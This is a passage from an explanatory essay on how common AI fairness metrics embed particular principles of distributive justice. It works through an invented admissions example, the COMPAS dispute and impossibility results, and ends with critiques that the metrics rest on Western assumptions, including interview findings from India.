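# Non-Western standards of distributive justice and the measurement of fairness in AI

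## Distributive justice and the common measures of fairness

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a training place or release before trial. A fairness measure (also called a "fairness metric") is a number that an auditor computes from such a system's decisions to show how fairly the system treats people or groups. Most common measures compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or caste. Some compare how often the system selects members of each group, and others compare how often it makes errors about them.

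Critics object that no such comparison is neutral. Anyone who treats a gap between two groups as unfair must already hold some view about who should get what, and the critics trace the view behind the common measures to Western law and philosophy, that is, to ideas from Europe and North America (which hardly agree among themselves). Their argument runs in four steps:

1. The common fairness measures rest on particular distribution principles, that is, on rules about the basis on which people should share a good.
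2. Those principles are distinctively Western.
3. Other societies hold different principles, and can defend them.
4. So nobody should apply the measures everywhere as if they were neutral.

If the common measures of fairness rest on particular principles, and people elsewhere hold different and defensible ones, then the measures are not neutral there, wherever their principles began. Western origin alone would be weak support for this conclusion, since a principle can start in one place and be right everywhere. Someone can accept that demographic parity, say, is not neutral and still recommend it in a given country, provided they give reasons for the principle behind it.

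### Principles for sharing goods

Distributive justice concerns how people share goods and burdens. Julian Lamont and Christi Favor, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, point out that distribution principles differ in the good they cover (such as income or opportunities), in who the recipients are (such as individuals or groups), and in the basis for sharing. Choosing a fairness measure also settles these matters, usually without discussion. The good is selection by the system, the recipients are groups, and the formula sets the basis for sharing.

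*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reviews the most prominent principles in the philosophical debate. The theories behind them all start from the moral equality of human beings but differ on what treating people as equals requires.

Under strict equality, everyone should have the same amount of the good, so an agency distributing it should give it where it most reduces overall inequality. Its defenders argue that equal shares are the only legitimate ones unless a person can justify a larger share to everybody else.

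Under a principle of desert, people should get what they deserve because of something about them or something they did, which philosophers call the desert-base. When people divide the gains of joint work, the usual candidates for the desert-base are how much each person contributed, how hard each worked, and what each gave up.

The sufficiency principle is that what matters is that everyone has enough, judged against a threshold such as the resources a person needs for health and autonomy. Gaps between people above the threshold do not count. (Statisticians use "sufficiency" for an unrelated condition on predictions.)

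Priority to the worst off means that a benefit has more moral value the worse off its recipient is. Unlike equality, it does not depend on comparing people. A poor person's claim is strong because she is poor, and would be just as strong if nobody were rich.

Equality of opportunity governs access to positions. In its formal version, anyone may apply, the best-qualified applicant gets the post, and traits such as race or sex play no part. The American philosopher John Rawls defended a more demanding version, in which people with the same native talent and willingness to use it have the same chance of success, whatever family they come from.

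These principles conflict even in simple cases. Suppose two people could hold either 1 and 10 units of some resource, or 1 unit each. Strict equality favours the second arrangement, although it leaves nobody better off, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Priority favours the first. Rawls's "difference principle" permits an inequality, such as higher earnings for productive people, only if it improves the position of the least advantaged as far as possible.

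Responsibility is the other main point of contention. In their plain forms, equality, sufficiency and priority would all require a society to keep resupplying someone who squanders every share he gets. Desert avoids this problem but partly rewards luck, because a worker's contribution depends in part on talents she did nothing to earn. Luck egalitarians would correct inequalities that come from brute luck, such as the family one is born into, but not those that come from gambles a person could have declined. Sufficiency faces a further difficulty because its threshold is somewhat arbitrary, yet the smallest gain below it outweighs the largest gain above it. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that political philosophy has not converged on one theory and probably never will. So even philosophers who share the Western tradition have no single agreed principle that a programmer could implement.

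### Predicting an attribute and allocating a good

Before applying any of this to an AI system, one has to separate two tasks that discussions of fairness often confuse. Kuppler and colleagues describe a public agency that has too little of a resource for all its clients. The agency needs a rule of the form "give this amount to a client if and only if the client has attribute Y". Choosing that rule, including Y, is the decision task. Often the agency cannot yet observe Y and must estimate it from what it knows about the client. This estimation is the prediction task.

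An employment office might predict which jobseekers will still be out of work six months after they register. The office must still decide how to use the prediction. It could offer courses to the people with the worst prospects, because they need help most, or to those with the best, because a course is more likely to lead them to a job. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the same structure in general terms, with a model that produces an estimate for each person and a separate decision rule, in the simplest case a single cut-off, that converts the estimates into decisions.

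Kuppler and colleagues think that most of the moral questions belong to the decision task. If women really face worse prospects in the labour market, they argue, the model's predictions should reflect this accurately so that the decision rule can direct more support to women. A model adjusted to show equal prospects would hide the injustice that the agency ought to correct.

A poor choice of Y can make an algorithm unfair. Baumann describes a widely used health-care algorithm meant to find patients with high needs. Its designers used past health-care costs as a proxy for need, and as a result fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

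### Twenty applicants for ten places

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. Twenty people apply for ten places on a training course, and a model ranks them from 1 to 20 by their estimated chance of completing it. Twelve applicants belong to group A and eight to group B, which has historically been excluded from education and work. A "qualified" applicant is one who would complete the course if admitted.

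| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, by rank | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19, 20 |
| Would complete the course | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 11 | 5, 9, 14, 16 |
| Below the poverty line | 8, 13, 17 | 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 |

In the example, we know whether the rejected applicants would have finished. A real agency observes completion only among the applicants it admits, and has to estimate it for the rest.

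The obvious rule is to admit the top ten. Eight places then go to group A (ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10) and two to group B (ranks 5 and 9). Everyone admitted except applicant 10 completes the course. This is fairly good prediction, but it misses three people who would have completed the course (11 in group A, and 14 and 16 in group B). Because the rule allocates places directly by the model's ranking, every ranking error near the cut-off means that someone loses a place.

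### The common measures

D = 1 means that the system selects an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified. P is the proportion of people for whom something is true, among those who meet the condition after the vertical bar. So P(D = 1 | A) is the proportion of group A that the system selects, or A's selection rate.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the two selection rates are equal:

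P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The selection-rate ratio turns the same comparison into one number, by dividing the lower rate by the higher:

P(D = 1 | B) / P(D = 1 | A)

A ratio of 1 means parity, and auditors often take 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value, a threshold that comes from US law.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two measures that bring in qualification. The equal opportunity measure holds when qualified members of each group have the same chance of selection:

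P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Despite its name, this is not the philosophical principle of equality of opportunity. It is a condition on a table of results, and it involves no inquiry into how people came to be qualified. Equalized odds is stricter. It keeps the condition on qualified applicants and adds the same condition for unqualified ones:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

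Predictive parity reverses the order of the question. It starts from the people whom the system selected and holds when the same proportion of them turn out to be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

The top-ten rule gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 8/12 (0.67) | 2/8 (0.25) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 7/8 | 2/4 |
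| Unqualified applicants selected | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Selected applicants who complete | 7/8 | 2/2 |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.67, or 0.375, less than half the 0.8 threshold. A qualified member of group A has a much better chance of a place than a qualified member of group B. Strictly speaking, the rule fails every measure on the list, but the numbers are too small to draw much from the last row. If applicant 9 had dropped out, group B's figure would have fallen from 2/2 to 1/2.

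Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that it permits careless selection. In the example, six places for group A and four for group B would give each group a selection rate of one half, even if the four places in B went to applicants 12, 18, 19 and 20, none of whom would finish. The second is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect prediction. If the course had twelve places and the agency could foresee exactly who would finish, it would admit eight of the twelve applicants in group A and four of the eight in group B. The selection rates would be 0.67 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.75, so a perfect prediction would fail both demographic parity and the 0.8 test, though it would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity. How far this counts against demographic parity depends on whether completing the course is the right ground for getting a place, which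 is a matter for the decision task.

All of these measures use only three facts about each applicant: group, qualification and whether the system selected them. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that two situations can have identical results on any oblivious test even though people would judge their fairness differently, because the causes behind the figures differ. None of the formulas uses the example's row on poverty. The top-ten rule admits two of the nine applicants below the poverty line (8 and 9), but every number in the table of results would be the same if the nine were quite different people.

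### The dispute over COMPAS

These measures became famous through a dispute about punishment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool developed by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts use such scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

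ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher risk and compared the results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
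|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as high-risk (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely not to have been flagged (the false negative rate). Northpointe replied with the bottom row, arguing that flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, so the tool satisfied predictive parity, or came close. Both sides calculated correctly but applied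 different measures to the same defendants.

These figures count new arrests rather than new crimes, and where police patrol one group more heavily, arrests will overstate the difference between groups. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 of its record matches and found errors in 3.75 percent of them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important problem in the datasets ProPublica had built for the two-year analysis, so the base rates of 51 and 39 percent are best taken as rough. The mathematical point that came out of the dispute does not depend on their exact values.

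Selection is a burden in COMPAS but a benefit in the training course, which matters when applying lessons from one to the other. A false positive in COMPAS hurts the person the tool flagged, whereas the person harmed in the course is the qualified applicant whom the model passed over. Kuppler and colleagues leave punishment out of their review because they treat it as a matter of retributive rather than distributive justice.

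### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used a short algebraic argument to show that ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness could not both have been met.

In a group of n people, the positives are those who have the predicted attribute, such as defendants who will be arrested again or applicants who will complete the course. Their share of the group is the base rate, p. FNR is the false negative rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are positives. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.

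The group contains p × n positives, and the tool catches a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. So the number of correct flags is

TP = p × n × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of all flags that are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who are not positives, (1 − p) × n. Putting the pieces together, n cancels, and

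FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV and FNR are the same in both groups. Then the last two factors are also the same, and the false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p). If the base rates differ, so do the false positive rates.

Suppose that, in each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, its false positive rates would be about 42 and 26 percent. Any tool of similar accuracy that satisfied predictive parity would therefore produce much of the gap that ProPublica found. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that critics had called too low.

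The equation allows one exception. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates, and it could miss the same share of positives in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem that removes this exception, because it covers people with low scores as well as high scores. They considered scores that serve as probabilities and set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70 percent of the people who receive a score of 0.7 are positives. Positives must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negatives.

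Their proof is easy to follow on the training course. Suppose the model gave each applicant a probability of completing, and let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones, the same in both groups as the conditions demand. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who are qualified. Group A has 4 unqualified and 8 qualified applicants, and group B has 4 of each. So

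4x + 8y = 8 (group A)

4x + 4y = 4 (group B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 4y = 4, so y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, the three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal. Both groups then yield the same equation, and the agency could satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though the scores would not show who is likely to finish. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly satisfy the three conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

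Demographic parity fits no better. The people in a group who are both selected and qualified can be counted from either side, and this gives

selection rate × PPV = base rate × share of qualified people selected

In each group, the selection rate times the PPV equals the base rate times the share of qualified people who are selected. Under the top-ten rule, this gives 8/12 × 7/8 = 8/12 × 7/8 for group A and 2/8 × 1 = 4/8 × 2/4 for group B. If two groups had equal selection rates, equal PPV and equal chances for the qualified, their base rates would also have to be equal, unless the system selected no qualified people. Because the base rates here are 2/3 and 1/2, a system that selects any qualified people must fail at least one of demographic parity, predictive parity and the equal opportunity measure.

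The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk scores, whether the scores come from a computer or a panel of human judges.

### Replies to the impossibility result

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Deborah Hellman surveys philosophical replies to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. One reply is to deny that both matter. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical condition that is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. On this view, unequal error rates are not unjust in themselves. Lily Hu answers that, unless prediction is perfect, a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white defendants, will still be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong. If she is right, calibration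 within the chosen groups does not ensure that a score is the same evidence about everyone who receives it, which is Hedden's reason for requiring calibration.

David Gray Grant favours error rates. He observes that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so the reliable ones among them have trouble showing that they are reliable. Applicants 14 and 16 in the example may be in this position, since both would complete the course but the model places them well below the cut-off. Grant's argument gives a reason to care about the 2/4 in group B. A defence of calibration alone would leave that reason out.

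Fabian Beigang instead proposes matching people who are alike in everything except the protected attribute, and then checking whether predictive parity and equalized odds hold among the matched pairs. This requires isolating the attribute, which some philosophers doubt is possible. If low income is part of what it is to belong to a subordinated race, matching on income removes some of what the comparison was meant to detect.

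Ben Green and Lily Hu reject the whole framing, arguing that an incompatibility between statistics does not make fairness impossible. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) discuss a more recent proposal by Otto Sahlgren, who uses tools from the philosophical literature on feasibility and reaches a cautiously optimistic view.

The philosophers in these exchanges accept the algebra but disagree about whether a score should mean the same for everyone, whether equally qualified people should run the same risk of error, and which people count as alike. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness. A developer who chooses predictive parity over equal error rates, or the reverse, therefore has to justify the choice with a view about what people are owed.

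## What the common measures assume about who should get what

The critics first argue that the common measures rest on particular principles of distribution. No such principle appears in the formulas, so testing this claim requires working backwards from each formula and asking what a person would have to believe to regard satisfying it as justice.

### Moral choices inside each measure

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break every measure into four choices. Whoever uses a measure must decide what counts as a benefit or harm to the people affected, which groups to compare, which differences between people give some of them a stronger claim than others, and what pattern the benefits should follow among people whose claims are equal. The pattern could be priority to the worst off, say, or a minimum for everyone. The common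 measures all use equality, so they share one form:

E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B)

E is an average, U is the benefit a person receives, and J is the feature that separates stronger claims from weaker ones. Among people with equal claims, members of groups A and B should receive the same average benefit. The measures differ in what they use for U and J.

| Measure | People it compares across groups | What counts as the benefit | What may justify unequal shares |
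|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants | Being selected | Nothing that differs between the groups |
| Equal opportunity measure | Qualified applicants | Being selected | Qualification; the unqualified have no claim |
| Equalized odds | Qualified with qualified, unqualified with unqualified | Being selected | Qualification |
| Predictive parity | Selected applicants | Turning out to be qualified | The system's own decision |

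Anyone who accepts demographic parity as justice on the training course must believe that groups A and B have equally strong claims to places, whatever proportion of each would finish. This assumption is weaker than strict equality between persons, because the measure compares only group averages.

Under the equal opportunity measure, only the twelve applicants who would finish have a claim to admission. The agency could admit every unqualified applicant from group A and none from group B, and the measure's value would not change. According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that uses this measure to compare male and female loan applicants assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one, that only people who would repay can have a claim to one, and that what happens to people who default does not matter. The bank must also want equal approval rates among good borrowers even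 if this makes both men and women worse off. A reasonable person could dispute any of these assumptions.

Equalized odds also covers unqualified applicants. An applicant who would drop out should have the same chance of being admitted by mistake whether they belong to group A or group B. Qualification is still the only difference that can justify unequal treatment. Predictive parity, strangely, bases equal claims on having been selected by the system itself.

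Assuming that selection is worth the same to everyone can cause serious harm. Baumann and colleagues imagine a drug that cures cancer but leaves some patients with severe side effects. They score a year of life at 0 for a patient cured without side effects, −0.4 for an untreated patient and −0.8 for a patient with side effects. If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected score of −0.8 × (1 − p), so it is better than no treatment only when p is above one half. A hospital that treats exactly those patients will treat a smaller share of a minority more prone to side effects than of the majority. To reach demographic parity, it could treat minority patients with a p of 0.3, whose expected score would fall from −0.4 to −0.56, or turn away majority patients whom the drug would probably help. The levelling-down objection applies to both options because each makes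 some patients worse off and none better off.

### Desert and equality of opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) starts from economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models divide the influences on a person's position into circumstances, for which she should not be held accountable, and "effort", a loose term for everything that can justify inequality. Opportunities are equal when people who have made the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

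Heidari and colleagues give each person two quantities. One is d, what she ought to receive given the things she is accountable for, and the other is a, what she actually receives. Her advantage is the difference:

u = a − d

In the version they derive from Rawls, a system is fair if people with the same d have the same spread of u in every group. If a is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and d is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, then among the qualified, u is 0 for those selected and −1 for those rejected. An equal spread of u among the qualified therefore means equal selection rates across groups. The same holds for the unqualified, so the result is equalized odds. If d is instead the same for everybody, the result is demographic parity. The two measures therefore rest on different beliefs about whether being likely to finish the course makes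 an applicant more deserving of a place.

Heidari and colleagues warn that a recorded outcome at best describes the present, which past injustice may have shaped. If some applicants in group B would drop out because earlier exclusion denied them schooling, anyone who relies on equalized odds holds them accountable for that.

To derive a version of predictive parity that also covers people the system rejects, Heidari and colleagues have to set d equal to the system's prediction and a equal to the real outcome. People then deserve whatever the system predicts for them. They concede that this sounds odd and defend it with the example of drunk driving, where the law holds equally risky drivers equally accountable even though only some of them cause an accident. Their other example is an online course where a system predicts, from how students have studied, whether they would pass an oral exam.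 Students use the prediction to decide when to sit the exam, and those who fail must wait a year. The assumptions are plausible there, but that prediction only advises students, whereas the prediction for the training course determines who gets a place.

Predictive parity also needs a different account of effort, which Heidari and colleagues take from the economist John Roemer. Roemer measures a person's effort by her rank among people in the same circumstances. Suppose Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob if effort is measured by years of education, but the same prospects as Ben if it is measured by rank within each sex, because she and Ben both rank first.

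Roemer's idea can be applied to the training course by using the model's ranking as a proxy for effort. The agency would then admit the top half of each group, which means applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 from group A and applicants 5, 9, 12 and 14 from group B. Nine of the ten would finish, as many as under the top-ten rule. This selection satisfies demographic parity and the equal opportunity measure, since it includes 6/8 of the qualified applicants in group A and 3/4 of those in group B. It fails predictive parity, because everyone admitted from group A finishes but only three of the four from group B do. These results depend on the invented numbers, but Heidari and colleagues use rank within one's own group to justify predictive parity, and here the same idea leads to a selection that violates it. Whether the idea supports predictive parity depends on what counts as effort and what counts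 as the benefit.

This analysis also gives a moral reading of the proof that predictive parity and equalized odds generally conflict. Heidari and colleagues say that the two measures rest on incompatible beliefs about what makes people deserving, and that usually at most one of these beliefs is acceptable in a given context. If so, an agency seldom has reason to want both measures. The argument is persuasive if desert is the only reason for using either measure, but it is a weaker answer to someone like Grant, who worries about error rates because disadvantaged people have trouble showing that they are reliable.

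An experiment in the same paper illustrates the harm a badly chosen measure can do. Heidari and colleagues used a dataset of 1,994 American communities to predict violent crime, and compared an existing method for evening out errors between mostly white and mostly non-white communities with one that maximises the average welfare of the worse-off group. The existing method quickly closed the gap in errors but left the disadvantaged group with very low welfare. The researchers made up the welfare formulas for illustration, so the experiment shows that evening out errors can conflict with improving the welfare of the worse-off group, but not how often this happens.

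### Allocations that do not depend on desert

All the theories reviewed by Kuppler and colleagues start from moral equality, the belief that institutions should treat everyone with equal concern and respect. The philosopher Will Kymlicka calls this shared premise the "egalitarian plateau". Strict egalitarians infer from it a presumption in favour of equal shares, while defenders of desert infer that institutions should treat people as responsible for what they do. Defenders of sufficiency infer that everybody should be able to lead a recognisably human life, and defenders of priority use much the same reasoning to put the worst off first. Moral equality therefore does not by itself support equal selection rates or equal error rates, and people who agree on it can still want an auditor to compute different measures.

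Kuppler and colleagues find only two links between the measures and theories of distributive justice. Measures based on prediction errors, including the equal opportunity measure, equalized odds and predictive parity, apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of errors. Demographic parity reflects luck egalitarianism, since it disregards differences that result from the group a person was born into.

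Kuppler and colleagues think the first link is a mistake. At the employment office, equalized odds allows the model to be wrong far more often about people who will stay unemployed than about people who will find work, as long as the error rates match for men and women. A person's poor prospects are a reason to give her support, not a less reliable prediction. They would rather apply strict equality and give everyone the same chance of a correct prediction.

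The second link holds only for some allocations. If an agency rewards desert, and luck has partly determined who looks deserving, demographic parity can help correct for the luck. If the agency distributes by need or priority, people's responsibility for their situation does not matter, and demographic parity can remove the difference that should guide the decision. Suppose 20 of 100 male jobseekers and 40 of 100 female ones face long unemployment, and the office has 60 places on a course. If everyone at risk gets a place, the selection rates are 20 percent for men and 40 percent for women, a ratio of 0.5. Demographic parity would require 30 places for each sex, so at least ten places would go to men who are not at risk, and at least ten women who are at risk would go without.

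Kuppler and colleagues conclude that measures built on equality of opportunity suit allocations based on deservingness, but fail where allocations should follow equality, sufficiency or priority. They call the overall connection between fairness measures and theories of justice "weak", and hold that satisfying a common measure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a just allocation. This is compatible with the exact derivations in the other two papers, because the specific moral assumptions from which each measure follows cover only a small part of what philosophers have defended.

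Attempts to match measures with principles also disagree. Heidari and colleagues derive both demographic parity and equalized odds from Rawls's idea of equal opportunity, whereas Kuppler and colleagues assign demographic parity to luck egalitarianism. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) describes a third scheme, from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. That scheme connects calibration with meritocracy, equal error rates with an equal distribution of burdens, and demographic parity with Rawls.

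The disagreement makes sense if a measure specifies which people have equal claims but leaves open why. One person may support demographic parity because she thinks every applicant has the same claim to a place, and another because he thinks the gap in qualifications comes from injustice. So the first step of the critics' argument holds in a modest form. Using a measure as the standard of justice rules out many principles, including some well-known Western ones, but still leaves more than one. A libertarian, as Heidari and colleagues describe the view, would let a firm use any algorithm it likes, including one that takes race into account, as long as the firm violates nobody's rights. Baumann and colleagues say it is unclear how a formula could express Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which holds that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have legitimately.

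### Ideal distributions and departures from them

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that matching measures with theories in this way skips a step, because most theories of distributive justice are about individuals, while the common measures compare groups. The paper proposes using a theory of justice to set the ideal distribution among individuals. Real systems always depart from that ideal, and a fairness measure then shows whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

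A system can give most people what they deserve and still treat one group worse than another. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a teacher marking students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one, so nearly all the marks are right, but all the wrong ones go to the small group. A system can also treat groups equally while ignoring what people deserve. A bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin favours no group, but whether a person deserves a loan has no influence on whether she gets one.

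The same holds when the ideal is sufficiency. A comparison of groups will reveal a problem if 95 percent of people have enough and the remaining 5 percent all belong to one group, but not if only 1 percent of people have enough and that share is the same in each group. Checking whether each group's average is above the threshold doesn't fix this, because a few rich members can pull the average above it even when 95 percent of the group fall just short. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, and separately ask how many people reach it overall.

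If places on the training course should go to people who would finish it, the equal opportunity measure detects the relevant errors, because it compares how often the top-ten rule rejects qualified applicants in each group. If places should instead go to people in poverty, the rule wrongly rejects applicants 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20. Only two of these seven would finish the course, so the measure leaves out the other five.

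A fairness measure can compare groups without requiring equality between them. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a proposal by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell called "levelling up", which would require a minimum selection rate or minimum accuracy for every group. The common measures, however, use equality both as the ideal (equal benefits for equally deserving people) and as the test (equal averages between groups).

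### Measures as diagnostic tools

One objection is that an auditor may compute a selection-rate ratio only to find out where to look, and leave questions of justice to whoever decides what to do next. Kuppler and colleagues similarly treat the measures as ways to detect gaps between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues go further in a later paper, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022). They use "fairness" only for predictions and "justice" only for the rule that allocates the good, and see "little room for moral debate" about predictions. On these definitions, a bank that allocates ten loans among 100 applicants by likelihood of repayment may have a just rule, if that is the right basis for lending, and still use an unfair algorithm, if the algorithm underestimates how reliably women repay.

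According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, they treat the difference only as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

The usual reply is that the auditor makes moral choices before computing anything. She has to choose the groups, and the data don't determine whether she should compare castes or income bands. She has to choose the outcome, and this choice can go badly wrong, as it did when a health-care algorithm used past costs as a proxy for need. She also has to choose how large a gap is worth acting on. A twelve-place course with perfect prediction had a selection-rate ratio of 0.75, so it fails a threshold of 0.8 and passes one of 0.7. Kong makes a related point about COMPAS, that a better statistic would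 not have settled the disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe over whether the burden of wrong predictions has to fall equally on both groups.

Even the standard that Kuppler and colleagues recommend for predictions rests on a principle of distribution. They want errors to be unrelated to any characteristic of the person. In their earlier paper, they defend equal chances of error by arguing that an unequal distribution needs a justification and that they can find none. Strict egalitarians make the same argument about the distribution of goods.

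The reply is strongest where people use the measure for more than raising questions. An auditor who computes a dozen figures and investigates the surprising ones commits herself to little. But a regulator who makes 0.8 a legal minimum, or a developer who trains a model until the gap disappears, has adopted the measure's assumptions as a rule for allocating goods. Technical work also tends to lose the separation between prediction and decision. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* observes that formal definitions often apply fairness criteria to the prediction model as if its output were the decision.

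### Poor applicants under the top-ten rule

As diagnostic tools, the common measures cannot reveal how a rule treats poor applicants, because poverty is not one of their inputs. The top-ten rule admits only two poor applicants, 8 and 9. Replacing applicant 10 with applicant 13, and applicant 5 with applicant 14, raises the number to four, because 13 and 14 are both poor. Each swap exchanges two people from the same group who are alike in whether they would finish, so every selection rate, error rate and completion rate stays the same. Replacing only applicant 8 with applicant 11 in the original top ten also leaves every rate unchanged, but lowers the number of poor applicants to one.

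The agency could respond by making poverty the protected attribute. This would reveal the gap, since the top-ten rule selects 2/9 of the poor applicants and 8/11 of the others, a ratio of about 0.31. But the target would still be equal selection rates for poor and better-off applicants. Suppose a different agency gives priority to the worst off, so it admits all nine poor applicants and gives the last place to applicant 1. Its selection rates are 9/9 for the poor and 1/11 for the others, a ratio of about 0.09. By this measure, the second agency is much less fair than the first, which rejected seven of the nine poor applicants.

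## The claim that these assumptions are Western

The common measures leave out several principles that Western philosophers have defended, including sufficiency and priority to the worst off. Critics nevertheless describe the assumptions behind the measures as Western. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, support this description with evidence of very different kinds. They cite the injustices that researchers study, the datasets and skin-colour scales they use, legal ideas such as equal opportunity, and the values of the Enlightenment. At least four claims are involved:

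- Auditors compare groups that matter in the West, above all by race and gender as Americans understand them.
- The tests follow a legal model from the United States.
- The distribution principles behind the tests are Western.
- Treating fairness as the chief moral standard for AI is itself a Western habit.

A person could accept any one of these complaints and reject the other three. An auditor in Delhi who compares castes instead of races addresses the complaint about categories, but she may still apply an American legal threshold.

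### Interviews about AI in India

Nithya Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google Research interviewed 36 experts for an hour each. All had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and two thirds lived in India. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. The researchers also used news reports, government documents and earlier research to analyse Indian AI systems and policies from 2009 onwards, starting with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.

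The first concerns data. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, most of them women, rural people or Adivasis (members of Indigenous tribes), so datasets that companies collect online leave them out. The records that do exist are often attributed to the wrong person, because women borrow phones and male heads of household answer surveys on their behalf. One interviewee had found women taking out loans in male relatives' names because they expected the credit-scoring system to be biased against them. Every fairness measure assumes that one row of data describes one person. If ten women borrow and repay in their husbands' names, an audit will count them as ten men who repaid their loans.

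The interviewees also thought that AI developers applied lower standards to Indian users and knew little about the poorest of them. Employers in some cities had given sanitation workers tracking devices with cameras and microphones, and some of the women avoided using the toilet for fear of being filmed. A blind passenger whose driver refused electronic payment had no way to report the refusal.

The third finding is that officials and the public readily trusted AI, while few journalists or researchers examined it. Delhi's police used a face-recognition service that reportedly could not distinguish boys from girls.

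Sambasivan and colleagues chose their interviewees for their experience of injustice, so the study is useful for discovering problems but can't reliably estimate how common they are. Most of its findings also concern data and institutions. Missing records, for example, would spoil an audit based on any principle of justice, including an Indian one. The interviews therefore give strong reasons to doubt that the usual measures work well in India, but much less reason to think that the principles behind them are foreign there.

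### Who does the research, and on whom

Sambasivan and colleagues also looked at the 138 papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, the leading conference on the fairness of AI systems. Only a few mentioned a non-Western country, and only one, on predictive policing in New Delhi, discussed one in any depth. Later counts cover more papers and show a similar pattern.

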